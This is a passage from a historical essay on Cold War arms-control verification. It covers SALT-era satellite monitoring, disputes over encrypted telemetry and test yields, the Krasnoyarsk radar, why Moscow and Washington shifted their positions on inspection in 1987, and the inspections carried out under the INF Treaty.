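The satellites were secret. In 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, warned that using them to check treaties could expose them. He proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite used only for verification, but the American government rejected the idea. Diplomats instead used the phrase "national technical means", a euphemism that the American and Soviet governments accepted without defining it.

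The SALT treaties did not list the monitoring systems they protected. Krass found this surprising in a treaty as detailed as SALT II, which spelled out what "independently targetable" meant. American officials feared that a list would expose sensitive systems and leave any it omitted unprotected. American negotiators also thought Moscow did not want to recognise US listening posts in third countries. The vagueness made agreement easier, but it let each side decide later which of the other's systems the treaties protected.

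In early 1972 the American delegation planned to state for the record that existing practices were legal, and the Soviets were to stay silent. In February the Soviet delegation decided to reply instead that Article XII was enough on its own. American officials then disagreed about whether to make a statement at all. An officer from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites, speculated that without one the Soviets might someday challenge the satellites or the ground stations. Krass thought the American government's public silence about its satellites made it easier for Soviet officials to tolerate them overhead. That silence ended in 1978, when President Jimmy Carter publicly admitted that the United States photographed the Soviet Union from space.

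Secrecy made it hard for negotiators to know what they were relying on. In 1970 and 1971, NRO officers complained that other agencies were describing the satellites' abilities on the NRO's behalf and exaggerating them. One officer wrote of the "patent optimism" in drafts prepared for the talks. The optimism had some benefits for the NRO. The Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON in 1969 to save money, then reversed the decision after analysts pointed out that its SALT proposals depended on the satellite.

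In October 1969 American officials considered an early idea for controlling MIRVs, a ban on tests that released several objects in space. Such a ban could also have covered American reconnaissance satellites, since each CORONA and GAMBIT satellite released two film capsules and HEXAGON would release four. Lew Allen, then a colonel at the NRO, reported that his office had tried and failed to find a definition that covered missile warheads but not film capsules. Capsules slowed down sharply high in the atmosphere and warheads usually did not, but an engineer could test a warhead with almost any weight or drag. No combination of timing, weight, drag and propulsion reliably distinguished the two.

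Another reason SALT I left out MIRVs was that the United States was about to deploy them and did not want to stop. The omission let both countries expand their arsenals greatly without adding launchers. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) records that the American ICBM force had about 2,200 warheads by the mid-1970s, and that the Soviet Union, with larger missiles and more of them, later overtook it.

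### Stored missiles, factories and mobile launchers

Counting launchers missed any missile that was not in one. SALT II banned storing extra missiles at launch sites and developing systems for "rapid reload", but it set no limit on missiles in warehouses elsewhere. Some Soviet missiles used a "cold launch", in which compressed gas pushed the missile out before its engine lit, so the silo could be used again. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* described an exercise in which Soviet crews practised reloading as many as forty SS-18 silos, moving the real equipment from place to place. American intelligence evidently noticed the exercise, but the treaty did not define "rapid" reload.

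The total number of missiles was harder to verify, because satellites could photograph a factory's roof and railway sidings but could not count finished missiles in closed wagons. Negotiators mostly dealt with this by not limiting production. The one clear exception was the SS-16, a mobile ICBM. Its first two stages were the same as those of the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile that the Soviets were free to build, so in SALT II the Soviets promised not to produce the SS-16's third stage. This was a sensible limit, but a third stage could be stored in any large shed, and no satellite could have confirmed that the Soviets had stopped making it.

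The Interim Agreement's ban on concealment had an exception for existing construction practices, and covers over shipyards and silos exposed this weakness. During 1974 American analysts saw concealment increase markedly around Soviet weapons programmes, and critics accused the Soviets of stretching canvas and planks over submarine yards. The Soviets claimed the exception. The State Department found that none of this had prevented verification, and that by early 1975 the concealment was no longer spreading. In 1977 the Americans objected to a net over a silo at a test range. The Soviets denied that the Interim Agreement applied, but took the net down. Negotiators used the dispute to improve SALT II, which banned shelters over silos if they impeded verification.

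Satellites could find silos, but mobile missiles were harder to detect because they could move in the weeks before a satellite returned to the region. When NRO planners worked out what a SALT agreement might require, their most demanding case included photographing built-up areas twice every six months to look for mobile missile defences. That alone would have taken two more HEXAGON missions a year, at an extra cost of $96 million, and would still have given a hidden vehicle months to move between photographs. A complete ban on mobile missiles would have made the search easier, but the SS-20 was legal and looked much like banned missiles.

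SALT's method of counting warheads gave only a maximum for each missile. When Reagan proposed in 1982 to cut each side's ballistic missile warheads from about 7,500 to 5,000, the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the two governments would first have to agree on how to count them.

### The dispute over coded telemetry

Soviet engineers began to encrypt missile telemetry in the mid-1970s. According to Krass, Moscow had learned through espionage how much American satellites could pick up. Encryption is simpler and cheaper than hiding a silo, and a properly used one-time key makes a message impossible for an eavesdropper to read.

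The CIA wanted SALT II to ban the encryption of telemetry altogether, since it had spent huge sums on satellites to collect those signals. Other American officials were less keen, and some apparently wanted their own armed forces to be able to encrypt. The United States never proposed a complete ban. The compromise allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except when this "impedes verification". The Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, said in 1979 that his country would not encrypt anything essential to checking the treaty, but the two sides had not agreed on what was essential.

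SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM, and a missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent from an existing type. For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, a difference of just 51 kilograms could make it a new type, and photographs could not show a change that small. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviets of developing two new types, the SS-24 and SS-25, and American newspapers reported that the telemetry from some SS-25 tests was completely encrypted.

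When American representatives complained in the commission, the Soviets asked which measurements they needed and were not getting. The question may have been sincere or a way to gather intelligence. The Americans would not answer, because doing so would have shown how they collected telemetry, how well they could read it and how much they depended on it. A government that kept its methods secret could not easily prove that the other side had obstructed them.

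The compromise wording caused this dispute, and secrecy then prevented a useful response. Detection was not at fault, since anyone listening could tell that the signals were coded. Krass doubted that the Soviets were encrypting to hide a violation, because encryption drew attention to the missiles in question. He suggested they might also be pressuring Washington to ratify SALT II. He thought a complete ban was the most promising remedy, and START later came close to one by making the two sides share their telemetry.

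### Nuclear tests near the limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American seismologists could easily detect explosions of that size, but had difficulty measuring how powerful they were from thousands of kilometres away.

The usual method starts from the size of the seismic wave. In simplified form,

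m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, b is roughly 0.75, and a depends on the rock at the test site and beneath it. The Americans knew their own site in Nevada best, and the hot rock deep below it absorbs much of a wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies above older and colder rock that absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a larger signal. Suppose an analyst uses a value of a that is 0.2 too low. The estimated yield will then be too high by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85. A perfectly legal test of 150 kilotons will appear to be one of 277.

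Under the treaty, each side was to give the other detailed data on two past tests at each site, which would have let seismologists correct their formulas. But the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, so the exchange did not take place for years. In a directive of early 1987, published by the State Department, Reagan repeated an earlier finding that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" and ordered more studies of how to estimate yields. Each government accused the other of violations, and Krass thought these accusations probably came from misread evidence.

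The problem was therefore measurement, and the United States made it worse by not ratifying the treaty. In 1990 the two governments added a protocol that allowed each to take measurements at the other's test sites.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In 1983, American satellites discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, well before it could work. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar placed inland could help guide a defence of the whole country. Since large radars take years to build, the rule was meant to give the other side plenty of warning of such a defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was deep in Siberia and faced across Soviet territory.

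Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. A large radar can do both jobs, so its purpose was open to some argument, but the photographs clearly showed its position and the direction it faced. The Reagan administration declared the radar a violation and raised the issue repeatedly. In early 1987 Reagan recorded that the Soviets had taken no corrective action.

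Later that year the Soviets stopped construction and let a group of American congressmen walk around the site with cameras and tape recorders. The visit was a remarkable concession, but it did not end the dispute. Halsted wrote in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* in January 1988 that the radar was the one major exception to a good Soviet record and would almost certainly be a violation once it was working. The congressmen had confirmed what satellites had shown four years earlier, but they had no power to make Moscow tear the radar down. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the treaty.

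American satellites had found the radar. The exception for space-tracking radars gave Moscow an excuse, but the main failure was in the response, since six years passed between the discovery and the Soviet admission. By then the commission was doing little to settle such disputes. Halsted, a former official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, blamed Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, for ordering the American commissioner to use it only for accusations. That may explain some of the delay, but Soviet officials could have admitted the truth through any channel.

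### Could inspectors have done better?

The Heritage Foundation study argued that SALT I had been verifiable mainly in theory. In its view, the Soviets searched the texts for gaps, and the Americans responded with legal arguments and nonbinding unilateral statements. Its best evidence of harm concerned the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The ABM Treaty banned testing air-defence equipment against ballistic missiles, and American intelligence suspected that the Soviets were using the SA-5's radar to track them. The tests stopped soon after the United States complained, but the Soviets had already carried out more than a dozen, which according to the study was enough to learn what they wanted.

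American sensors had detected nearly every item on the study's list, which supports its complaint about wording and slow responses more than its doubts about the sensors. But a list of detected violations can't show how many others went unnoticed, and the SS-23s that turned up in East Germany in 1990 show that whole groups of missiles could go undetected.

Krass answered that a violation large enough to matter would be hard to hide. One American writer had imagined the Soviets hiding 500 MIRVed ICBMs in ordinary-looking buildings. Each missile would be 25 to 30 metres long, and the plan would need warheads, communications and thousands of people, any of whom might reveal it over many years. Soviet leaders would then have to risk their country on a surprise attack. Krass's argument is convincing for 500 missiles, when each side had thousands of warheads, but weaker for a treaty that cuts forces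 to low numbers.

He also thought that politics affected how officials read the evidence, a problem that better sensors would not have solved. In the 1970s, when American leaders wanted SALT to succeed, mid-level intelligence officials tended to filter out ambiguous signs of cheating. Under Reagan, they passed such signs on with the worst interpretation.

Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the ABM Treaty for Nixon, said that if he had to choose between national technical means and on-site inspection to check it, he would choose national technical means. Halsted, who reported this, explained that Smith worried about the ambiguities inspection could raise. If inspectors visit a suspicious place and find nothing, the host may be innocent or may have moved the evidence, and a government that already suspects cheating will probably believe the evidence was moved.

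Another of Krass's objections to surprise visits was that no government would admit inspectors where it knew they would find a violation, so in practice the warning sign would be a refusal. But Krass knew that a government might refuse only to protect its other secrets, as Iraq later did.

Krass tried to show that inspectors could achieve little even in what most experts considered their strongest case, a suspected underground nuclear test. Seismographs might narrow the location to 100 square kilometres. A five-kiloton explosion would fracture rock across a circle about 700 metres wide, or 0.4 square kilometres, so one drill hole would have at best a 1 in 250 chance of hitting the fractured rock. A team would need 125 holes for an even chance of finding the test and 225 for a 90 per cent chance. Drilling them in four to six months would mean completing at least one hole a day, each 100 to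 200 metres deep. Krass admitted that the estimate was crude and that aftershocks might narrow the search.

However, most of what SALT's satellites missed was unlike a buried test. Inspectors who know where a missile is can measure it or look under its nose cone, and inspectors at a factory gate can count what comes out. Krass accepted routine checks of this kind at declared sites but objected to visits on demand, and in 1985 he put the chances that governments would soon accept such visits at "virtually nil". He believed that inspection required a good deal of trust, and so became possible only as it became less necessary. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that provided for many inspections, ten months after Reagan had formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking most of the earlier treaties.

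## Why Moscow accepted inspectors in 1987 and Washington limited where they could go

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. Over the next three years, his government accepted inspections that Soviet leaders had refused since 1946. It first allowed earthquake monitors and inspections of army exercises, which exposed few secrets, and later allowed inspections of missile bases. American officials had demanded such access for decades, but in August 1987 they dropped their most ambitious demand, largely because they did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same rights in the United States.

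### Stockholm and the seismic stations

In September 1986, diplomats from 35 states meeting in Stockholm agreed on measures to reduce the risk that someone in Europe would mistake a military exercise for an attack. The Stockholm Document required each state to announce exercises of 13,000 troops or more at least six weeks ahead. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the host could not refuse. The host had to admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours and let them look around for two days.

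This was a sharp change. In February 1986, at separate talks on cutting troops in Central Europe, the Soviet bloc had proposed inspections that the host could refuse, according to a State Department briefing paper. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, went to Stockholm himself that August to announce the new position.

No state had to accept more than three inspections a year. Inspectors could watch soldiers in the field but could not enter defence installations, such as missile bases, or other restricted areas. American officers carried out the first of these inspections in late August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

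In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor each country's main nuclear test site. By July American scientists were running seismometers in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the secret Soviet site.

The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous summer, so there were no explosions to record. When it resumed testing in February 1987, the scientists had to switch off their instruments during tests. They still learned how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which American analysts needed to know to estimate the power of Soviet explosions. Gorbachev gained favourable publicity and gave up little, because the arrangement bound neither government.

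### From Reykjavik to the American proposals of March 1987

The INF talks concerned more sensitive places. In 1979 the NATO allies decided to answer the Soviet SS-20 with new American missiles in Western Europe, while also offering to negotiate. They planned to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, which are slower and fly like small aircraft. In 1981 Reagan proposed the zero option, under which neither side would keep any intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets rejected it and walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany. They returned in March 1985.

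Inspection mattered more in these talks than it had for SALT because the missiles were mobile. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that even a better satellite could not guarantee that the Americans would detect cheating with them.

At their October 1986 summit in Reykjavik, Iceland, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in principle that each side would keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, with none in Europe. They also agreed to exchange data, let observers watch the destruction of missiles, and allow inspection of the remaining missiles. But Gorbachev would accept these terms only as part of a package that restricted Reagan's planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the summit ended without a deal.

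The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote a secret history of the talks, which its executive secretary circulated in March 1988. According to this history, *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (Staples, 1988), the Soviets accepted the principles of verification after Reykjavik but were reluctant to discuss details, even about watching missiles being destroyed.

On 25 February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate the INF question from the package, according to a summary of Yakovlev's memorandum by the National Security Archive (2019), an American research institute. Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics. A scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office, so Moscow needed a major initiative soon if it wanted any agreement with him. A new offer would also draw attention away from the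 Soviet nuclear tests due to resume the next day.

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, agreed on 26 February, and Gorbachev announced the decision two days later. According to the Archive's summaries, neither the memorandum nor the meeting dealt with inspection.

American negotiators presented a draft treaty on 4 March and their inspection proposals on 12 March. The delay gave them time to deal with objections from allies, especially West Germany, whose bases Soviet inspectors would visit. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported that about 200 people from each side would be stationed permanently at six to 14 of the other's missile facilities. Inspectors could also visit any suspect site at short notice, and the host would have no right to refuse.

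In principle the Soviets could have asked to see the CIA's headquarters. An American official told the newspaper that if they did, the United States would demand to see the KGB's. He expected both sides to show restraint, and did not think the Soviets would abuse the right, since they had more to lose than to gain. CIA analysts had made a similar judgement in 1951.

### What the Soviets offered in public and in writing

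The National Security Archive says Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting their March proposal for inspection at "any time and place". Two of the Archive's historians, Savranskaya and Blanton, make the same claim in almost the same words in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, and add that the Soviets introduced the principle themselves in late March and went well beyond what the Americans would accept. According to the Archive, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more thorough verification system on 14 April than Washington was ready for.

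The draft treaty that Soviet negotiators presented on 27 April was more modest. Staples's history reports that it contained some form of most American measures but left out inspections of suspect sites and inspections to check the initial data. It went further than the American proposals in a few places, such as by requiring inspection of test ranges and of private factories working for the government. It left many details to a later document, which the Soviets did not supply.

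By June the Soviets were demanding access to American bases in every foreign country, and to any site near the missile deployments in host countries. In public they claimed the right to inspect any American base or factory anywhere, but in Geneva their negotiators could not explain key parts of the Soviet position.

These accounts partly describe different things. The Archive relies heavily on conversations between leaders and on Soviet records, while the American history follows the texts that negotiators exchanged. A draft treaty is better evidence than a leader's promise of what a government would commit to. But the American history has its own bias, since it was meant to show senators that American persistence had produced the treaty.

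Maynard Glitman led the American INF delegation from 1985. In an interview published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, he said the Soviets tried to score propaganda points by taking positions that seemed more open than the American ones. He did not believe they were ready to put some of those positions into practice.

Soviet conduct that autumn supports him. The Americans wanted inspectors to arrive within a few hours of naming a site, but Soviet negotiators at first argued that the host needed time to prepare. The Soviets also at first wanted inspectors to count the missiles the host showed them, while the Americans wanted to look in any structure big enough to hide one. Near the end of the talks, the Soviets wanted to open containers large enough for the smallest stage, or section, of a Pershing missile, but would not let the Americans do the same for the SS-20. They gave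 way after Glitman walked out of the room.

Soviet officials were also hiding information about the Oka missile, known in the West as the SS-23. They had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500, but Gorbachev had agreed to include it. Savranskaya and Blanton found papers prepared for a high-level meeting in Moscow on 16 October 1987, in which the real range of a modified version was given as up to 600 kilometres. The drafters recommended not telling the Americans.

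Even so, the Soviets accepted the American position on short notice and on searching structures. In December they also agreed in principle to suspect-site inspections in START, the planned treaty on long-range weapons. These concessions make it hard to argue that all their talk of openness was a bluff. Whether they would have accepted such inspections in the INF Treaty is unknown, because the Americans withdrew the proposal first.

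### Why the Soviets changed their position

Soviet leaders had to decide whether they wanted the treaty and whether it was worth admitting inspectors to get it. Most of the evidence is about the first decision.

The Pershing II gave Moscow a strong military reason to accept a treaty with inspections. Soviet officials believed the missile had a range of about 2,400 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow from West Germany, and feared it could kill their leaders with almost no warning. The Americans put its range at 1,800 kilometres. Gorbachev told colleagues before a summit that the missiles were like "a gun pressed to our temple". *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), written by former American officials, points out that the Soviets never showed any willingness to sign a treaty that let the Pershing II stay. They eventually gave up all their own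 missiles of this class to remove it.

When the first Pershing missiles arrived in 1983, the Soviet government of the time walked out of the arms talks. The missiles gave Moscow a reason to bargain, but they cannot explain why it waited until 1986 and 1987 to make its main concessions.

Gorbachev's own role fits the timing better. He overrode his armed forces when he conceded the Oka missile. He and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, kept Akhromeyev out of the April meeting with Shultz until they had made the concession. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov and other opponents. A weaker leader, or one less interested in a treaty, might well have given in to these opponents.

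Not everyone in the military was hostile, however. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 had found that Soviet armies could not advance even 50 kilometres a day across a nuclear battlefield, though their plans assumed 150, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation. Akhromeyev and his staff also drafted Gorbachev's January 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons. Some of them expected Washington to refuse. According to one Soviet general, Akhromeyev reasoned that if the Americans accepted, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional forces.

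Economic strain is a plausible motive for Gorbachev's whole foreign policy. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that reviving the country meant freeing it from the burden of the arms race. Economic strain is a weaker explanation for the INF Treaty in particular, because intermediate-range missiles were a small part of Soviet forces, the Oka missile was new and already paid for, and destroying it cost more money. Gorbachev expected the larger savings later. He hoped to sign a treaty in 1988 that would halve long-range weapons, and the INF Treaty was a step towards it.

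Secrecy may also have mattered less because inspectors would no longer expose a hidden weakness, as they would have in 1961. In the same diary entry, Chernyaev credited Gorbachev with recognising that nobody would attack the country even if it disarmed completely. A leader who believed that had less reason to fear revealing targets. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the handling of the Oka shows that habits of secrecy survived.

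Public opinion clearly influenced the timing. Yakovlev and Shevardnadze both worried about how Europeans would react to the renewed nuclear tests. Offering more inspection than the Americans wanted also carried little risk as long as Washington was likely to refuse. Public relations explains the most extravagant offers, but not why the Soviets signed a treaty with real inspections.

The best-supported explanation is that Soviet leaders wanted the treaty for other reasons and accepted inspectors to get it. Bohlen and colleagues write that verification was a "treaty breaker" for Washington and that the Soviets, who had already secured the removal of the American missiles, recognised this. A total ban also made inspections easier to accept, because most of the bases that inspectors visited would soon have no missiles of this class left to hide. The Soviet General Staff's archives are still closed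 to historians, so nobody can yet say how its officers weighed the risks.

### The American retreat

American support for inspection had always been weaker than it looked. In August 1985 a CIA official sent the agency's director a note about a brochure on inspection (CIA 1985). He asked why the United States would want a treaty so sweeping that its security depended on inspecting a large, hostile country that was "neurotic about secrecy and deception".

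Some officials asked for unlimited inspection because they expected the Soviets to refuse. In recollections published in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), a diplomat accused substantial parts of the Reagan administration of not wanting a treaty and of backing "anywhere, anytime" inspections because the idea was unrealistic. Time magazine reported in 1987 that some hard-liners had seen the demand as a way to make Moscow reject an agreement.

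Glitman described a more innocent cause. His team would think of a way the Soviets might cheat, which he called the nightmare, and then of a measure to prevent it, which he called the dream. The next day someone would find a way around that measure and the work would start again, so the officials could never agree that the rules were good enough.

The inspection rules applied equally to both sides, so every addition to the American proposal also gave Soviet inspectors more access. Colonel Bob Linhard, who handled the treaty on the National Security Council staff, called this the "Fruit Loops problem", after the breakfast cereal. The proposal had become so broad that the Soviets could have demanded to check a Kellogg's cereal factory for missiles, and the United States would have had to let them in. Glitman thought this was nonsense, but the same rule would also have given Soviet inspectors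 access to factories with real secrets.

A Pentagon official told Time that the thought of Soviet inspectors inside a missile plant run by Martin Marietta, a large contractor, "drove our people up the wall". Senator Dale Bumpers had argued in March that Congress would need to pass a new law before Soviet inspectors could enter private plants, though Pentagon officials disagreed.

*An Assessment of the Utility of On Site Inspection for INF*, a Cold War study that appeared online in 2021, had considered how inspection would affect American Pershing units. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group that supports such treaties, was therefore exaggerating when he told Time that nobody had thought seriously about the effect of Soviet inspections on the United States. But a general study did not force each agency to decide which of its own buildings it would open. That decision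 became urgent on 22 July, when Gorbachev accepted a total ban. In August, Shevardnadze proposed very strict inspection of missile sites, factories and chemical weapons installations.

In late August Reagan approved a narrower proposal. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that the new proposal dropped the demand for permanent inspectors at missile factories and sharply limited short-notice visits to suspect sites. The CIA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had insisted that these visits avoid places where inspectors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany objected to visits near their sensitive bases.

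Officials gave different reasons. Some told the Los Angeles Times that the main cause was opposition from intelligence agencies and allies, and that the total ban was secondary. In public the administration emphasised the ban, claiming that there would no longer be any missile factories or working launch sites to inspect. Staples's history gives both reasons. After Gorbachev accepted the ban, it says, the Americans reconsidered suspect-site inspections and weighed the benefits of inspecting against Soviet access to "sensitive facilities or privately owned property". It does not mention objections from particular agencies.

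The newspaper's account is more convincing, because a total ban made cheating harder to hide everywhere and so cannot explain why the agencies wanted certain kinds of places exempted. Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's adviser on arms control, came close to admitting that the newspaper's account was right in a speech of 15 December 1987, reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said that only inspections anywhere and at any time would offer hope of guaranteeing that the Soviets had hidden no missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right was not in America's interests.

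The Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov welcomed the change and predicted that diplomats could now settle the remaining problems. American conservatives were angry. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation complained that the new proposals did not guarantee against Soviet cheating, and Senator Orrin Hatch, usually a White House ally, expected an outcry for stronger measures. In a paper for the same foundation that came out that week, Dewey called for very strict verification.

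The final treaty limited short-notice inspections to declared sites. Bohlen and colleagues list suspect sites among the places open to inspection, but the end of Staples's history shows that the Americans had dropped their demand to inspect them. The administration's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* presented the result as a deliberate balance that helped verify Soviet compliance while protecting American and allied forces not covered by the treaty and "other sensitive intelligence and defense facilities".

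The Soviets reversed part of the retreat. In October they disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 closely resembled that of the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty allowed, and that the same factory assembled both missiles. They offered to let Americans monitor the plant's gates permanently, and in return asked for a post at an American plant in Utah. Bohlen and colleagues saw no comparable verification problem at the Utah plant, but the Soviets wanted visible equality.

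Secrecy inside each government caused a problem late in the negotiations. Glitman's team discovered that the United States had test rockets with ranges covered by the treaty. The officials in charge of the rockets apparently did not know that the negotiations affected their work. The Soviets had similar rockets. The two sides exchanged diagrams and agreed that each could keep up to 35 launchers for such rockets if it used the rockets only for research and announced their flights.

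### Why a total ban was easier to check than 100 warheads

Under the Reykjavik formula, the Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s with three warheads each. These missiles were a small fraction of its force, but they would have needed bases, trained crews, spare parts and repair shops, all of them legal. Someone hiding extra missiles could have used the same crews and factories.

Suppose the Soviets kept the 33 permitted missiles and hid ten more. If an American satellite photographed one SS-20 on a road, and each missile was equally likely to be there, the chance that it was illegal would be 10 in 43, or about 23 per cent. To prove a violation, the Americans would have to find 33 more at the same time. Under a total ban, one clear photograph would be enough once the deadline for destroying the missiles had passed.

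| What American monitors might find | If each side kept 100 warheads | After a total ban |
|---|---|---|
| An SS-20 on a road | Possibly a permitted missile | A violation |
| A test flight of an SS-20 | Permitted, to check that the missiles still worked | A violation |
| Crews practising with SS-20 launchers | Permitted | A violation |
| A factory making SS-20s | Possibly making replacements | A violation |

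For Nitze, the second and third rows mattered most. He accepted that the Soviets might hide some missiles, but argued that they could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. A force without testing, training or bases, he argued, would have little military value. His argument is convincing for a large force meant to last for years. It is less convincing for a few missiles that another country's army already knows how to operate, such as the SS-23s found in Eastern Europe in 1990.

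The ban also depended on destroying the missiles quickly. The Soviets had wanted five years, and during that time both sides would have needed test flights to make sure the remaining missiles worked. When they settled on three years, negotiators could prohibit production and test flights altogether.

American officials had repeatedly told the Soviets that eliminating the last 100 warheads would make verification simpler. The two governments' records disagree about which side wanted to keep them. In Staples's history, the Soviets insisted on keeping the 100 while the Americans preferred zero. The National Security Archive, however, reports that Gorbachev offered Shultz a worldwide ban in April, and that Shultz did not seem to understand the offer, probably because his instructions did not cover it. Two days later, Shevardnadze complained to the Politburo that the Americans wanted to keep 100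 and opposed a worldwide ban.

The advantage did not apply to START, which would reduce long-range missiles without abolishing them. Nitze said this was why START would need suspect-site inspections and more monitoring of factories. American agencies would therefore face the same problem again.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the two governments tried opening their nuclear test sites to each other. They were still arguing over whether Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit set in 1974. The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions at the test site, while Soviet officials preferred to rely on distant seismometers. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side let the other measure one test by both methods. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an explosion on 17 August, and Americans went to Kazakhstan for one on 14 September.

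The American method used a cable in a hole drilled a short distance from the bomb. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. Instruments on the surface sent electrical pulses down the cable and timed their return, which showed how quickly the cable was shortening. From this, scientists could calculate the speed of the shock wave and then the power of the explosion. The result did not depend on the deep rock between Kazakhstan and a distant seismometer, which had caused much of the earlier dispute.

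The cable could also pick up the electrical pulse from the bomb, which might reveal something about its design, so the host needed a way to block that signal without spoiling the measurement. Foreign technicians also had to work for weeks at one of the host's most secret sites, where they could observe its drilling and test preparations.

Each side knew months in advance which explosion the other would measure, so the experiment could not have caught a government that was cheating. But it showed that a rival could bring its own equipment to a nuclear test without learning how the bomb worked. The 1990 protocol gave each side the right to make such visits for any test the other planned to exceed 50 kilotons.

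## What inspectors did at declared missile sites under the INF Treaty

After Washington dropped its demand to search suspect sites, INF inspectors could visit only places the other government had listed. The two governments exchanged their first lists before signing the treaty in December 1987 and updated them when it took effect on 1 June 1988. In the updated lists, the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers at 130 sites, and the United States declared 846 missiles and 289 launchers at 31.

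The lists gave each site's latitude and longitude to the nearest second (about 30 metres) and included a diagram marking the boundary of the area open to inspectors. For each type of missile, they provided photographs, the number of warheads, and the length, diameter and weight of its stages. An official history, Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), describes how inspectors used this information. The Federation of American Scientists, a private research group, has put chapters of it online.

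Sources disagree slightly on the number of Soviet sites, partly because one place could hold several facilities. In *The INF Treaty*, Roland Lajoie, the American general who ran the agency that carried out the inspections, counted 133 "inspectable activities" at 117 locations.

### Counting, destroying and closing

Baseline inspections came first, from 1 July to 29 August 1988. Each side visited the other's listed sites to check that the declared equipment was there. In those 60 days, American teams inspected 129 Soviet sites, all but the missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, where they set up a permanent post at the gates. Inspectors from the two countries recorded 7,681 items, compared with the 7,771 listed. The difference may be because the Soviets had begun destroying missiles before the count ended.

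In elimination inspections, teams of up to 20 inspectors stayed at a destruction site until the work was finished. The Soviets destroyed some SS-20s by blowing them up at Kapustin Yar, a missile test range, and others by launching them. The Americans bolted their Pershing missiles to a stand, burned off the fuel and crushed the casings. They sawed their cruise missiles in half, working around the clock for a weekend while the Soviet inspectors watched.

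Before destroying a missile, its owner removed and kept the nuclear warhead and guidance system. Richter points out in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the treaty had no provisions for counting or dismantling warheads. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a missile no longer existed, but not what had happened to its warhead.

Closeout inspections confirmed that a site no longer supported the banned missiles. In July 1988, an American team inspected the barracks, the vehicle pool and a former firing position at Hranice in Czechoslovakia, where the Soviets had based SS-12s. The Czechoslovak army had already taken over the barracks, so the inspectors also checked some of the army's vehicles.

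Short-notice inspections let each side return to the other's listed sites, including ones that had since closed, for 13 years. The treaty allowed each side 20 inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. These inspections mattered most at bases that the Soviets had converted for the SS-25, a permitted missile that resembled the banned SS-20.

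The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives the number of visits up to June of that year, excluding the permanent posts at two factories.

| Type of inspection | Purpose | Largest team | By the US | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the lists | 10 | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | Watch equipment being destroyed | 20 | 137 | 109 |
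| Closeout | Confirm that a site had given up its missile role | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | Recheck listed sites, open or closed | 10 | 105 | 105 |

The two sides' numbers differ in the first three rows because the Soviet Union had more sites and more missiles. In the last row, both sides reached 105, the most short-notice visits the treaty allowed in six years.

### A short-notice visit, hour by hour

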